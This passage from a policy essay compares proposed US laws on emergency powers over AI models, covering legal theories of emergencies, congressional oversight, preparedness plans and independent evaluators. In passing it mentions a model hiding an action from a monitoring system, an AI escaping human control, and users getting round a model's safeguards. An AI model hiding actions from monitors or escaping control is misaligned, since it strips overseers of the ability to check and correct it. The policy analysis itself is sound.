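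Gross's alternative leaves the ordinary rules as they are. If an official believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe, the official may break the law but must openly admit it. The public then decides, through legislators, courts or elections, whether to approve. His example is a police officer who tortures a suspect to find a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. Torture would remain illegal in every case, and the officer might go to prison or receive immunity. Gross argues that this uncertainty would deter officials from breaking the law lightly.

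The order against Fable 5 is an example of what worried Gross. It stretched export law, and the next official can try the same argument. Under his proposal, the commerce secretary would have said that no law clearly allowed the order, explained why it was necessary anyway, and asked Congress to approve it, which would have left the meaning of export law unchanged.

The proposal depends on officials admitting what they did, even when that could ruin them. President Bush kept his 2001 surveillance programme secret, and Congress gave the phone companies immunity only after a newspaper had exposed the programme. This was approval after the fact, as Gross recommends, but without the confession that was supposed to come first. The deterrent is also weakest just after an attack, when a president can be fairly confident that a frightened public will approve of an illegal act such as taking down a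 Chinese model.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) criticise both the wish to set the Constitution aside during emergencies and the claim that doing so would protect it from distortion.

### When courts and legislators defer

Ackerman relies on legislators and Gross on the public, but both schemes fail if the people meant to judge the government simply trust it. Good evidence suggests they often do. The National Emergencies Act required each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending any emergency still in force, but for more than 40 years neither chamber voted on whether to end one. France's highest administrative court announced that it would apply its strictest standard to emergency measures, but *Permanent Emergency*, an article on the design of emergency constitutions, reports that courts applied a weaker one to nearly half of the measures.

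*The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021) describes courts that resisted governments during the pandemic as well as courts that deferred to them. In May 2020 the US Supreme Court let California limit attendance at religious services, but in November it blocked similar limits in New York. Both votes were 5–4, and a new justice had joined in between, so the change may have had more to do with the court's membership than with fading fear.

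A rule is therefore more likely to work if it takes effect without anyone having to be brave. The duty to consider ending an emergency failed because nothing happened when Congress ignored it. If the law had ended each emergency automatically after six months, emergencies would have ended even when Congress did nothing. Automatic expiry has almost no drawbacks apart from the risk that a useful power lapses during a political dispute, which is why agencies that use the power usually oppose automatic expiry.

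### How the July bills compare

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to these standards than the AI Kill Switch Act, mainly because its emergency orders expire. It also requires the commerce secretary to tell four congressional committees within three days of issuing or renewing an order. The Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is narrower too, since it requires a risk of catastrophic harm. Under the Kill Switch Act, the government could order a shutdown because a model had hidden an action from a monitoring system, even if no harm followed. The order is supposed to be proportionate, but the department that issues it also decides what counts as proportionate.

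The FRONTIER Act is weaker at the start of an emergency. Companies would usually have to wait longer to go to court than under the Kill Switch Act, and the secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The public might therefore learn little about the first 45 days, when the evidence would be weakest.

Neither bill requires Congress to vote. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order, a final order and one renewal could together last 225 days on the secretary's authority alone. By then, Ackerman's scheme would require approval from 80 per cent of both chambers. He designed it for powers such as mass detention, so it would be too strict for an order restricting one company's model. Requiring a simple majority for the first renewal would be a reasonable compromise.

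### Restraint or ready instrument

A law written in advance may restrain officials, or it may give them a power they would otherwise lack. Countries whose constitutions make emergencies easier to declare have seen worse abuses after natural disasters, which suggests caution in writing such laws. But officials without a suitable law may still try to act. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that in July 2026, although there had been no attack, officials floated a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models.

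Suppose there are ten AI scares. Without a law granting emergency powers, officials act in only two because their authority is doubtful, but each order lasts 200 days. With the law, they act in six, and each order lasts 60 days. The law triples the number of orders but reduces the total time under them from 400 days to 360. If renewals stretched the average order to 90 days, the total would rise to 540. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the limits on renewal matter more than whether the power exists.

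A new law restrains officials best if it also closes off their other options. The FRONTIER Act would stop officials from using those options against developers, though not against people who have downloaded weights. This limit on officials is the bill's most valuable protection against a repeat of the Fable order.

Writing the law early also leaves time to correct it. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors spent seven weeks revising their first draft. Incidents still affect what goes into the bill. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

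### Emergency plans and who should write them

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed proposal for planning. It considers three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, or users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. It recommends that the US government create an AI emergency unit, write plans with specific triggers, hold regular drills, and settle which agency does what. It also recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with AI company employees, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power plants.

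Interviews and inspectors would give little direct warning about a model from Moonshot, but they could still help because open models tend to match closed ones some months later. If inspectors found that a closed model could break into hospital networks, that finding could trigger a planned six-month programme to protect hospitals before an open model could do the same. Companies might object to the inspectors because of trade secrets.

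Drills can reveal problems, but someone then has to fix them. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. It exposed shortages of equipment and confusion over who was in charge. Both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived months later.

A secret plan could make a crisis more dangerous. Since the 1950s, American administrations have kept draft presidential orders ready for a nuclear war. Early versions provided for censorship and the detention of people the government considered dangerous. An AI plan could contain similar draft orders to search download records. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring officials to show the whole plan to opposition members and to state in it when each measure would end.

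Leicht wants to keep expertise outside the intelligence agencies for a related reason. Once officials classify the important information, those agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders can't check that claim. He would rather strengthen civilian bodies such as CAISI. Civilian control makes oversight easier, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. The Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable, is also a civilian agency.

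He also hopes that independent evaluators will become so good at testing models that governments can't justify doing all the testing in secret. After the Hugging Face break-in, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, took on the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would build on this by requiring the largest developers to hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months. The sponsors' June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also had a part on protecting whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act has no section devoted to them.

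Evaluators may be lenient with companies that choose and pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than those the factories had hired, and the factories polluted less. The FRONTIER Act bars evaluators with ties to the industry but lets developers choose among licensed evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would be a cheap improvement, though developers would probably resist letting someone they didn't choose examine their most valuable secrets.

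Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, including Chinese ones, and giving those that pass access to the American market. This would judge models by their risks instead of their country of origin. But it would give the testers power over which models everyone else may use, so it needs the same safeguards as an emergency power, including published reasons and a right of appeal.

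### If open models disappeared

Patching, DNA screening and vaccines would be just as useful if nobody ever released another open model, because attackers could still use closed models, stolen weights or the copies they already have. Vaccines also help against natural epidemics. An investigator would still be useful, and would often find the answer sooner because closed developers keep records of what their users ask.

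Limits on emergency powers would become more important if everyone depended on a few closed models, because each order to a company would affect far more people. Inspectors and shutdown orders are useful mainly for models that a company still controls. A country that spent its whole budget on them would be poorly prepared for an attack using weights that someone had already downloaded.
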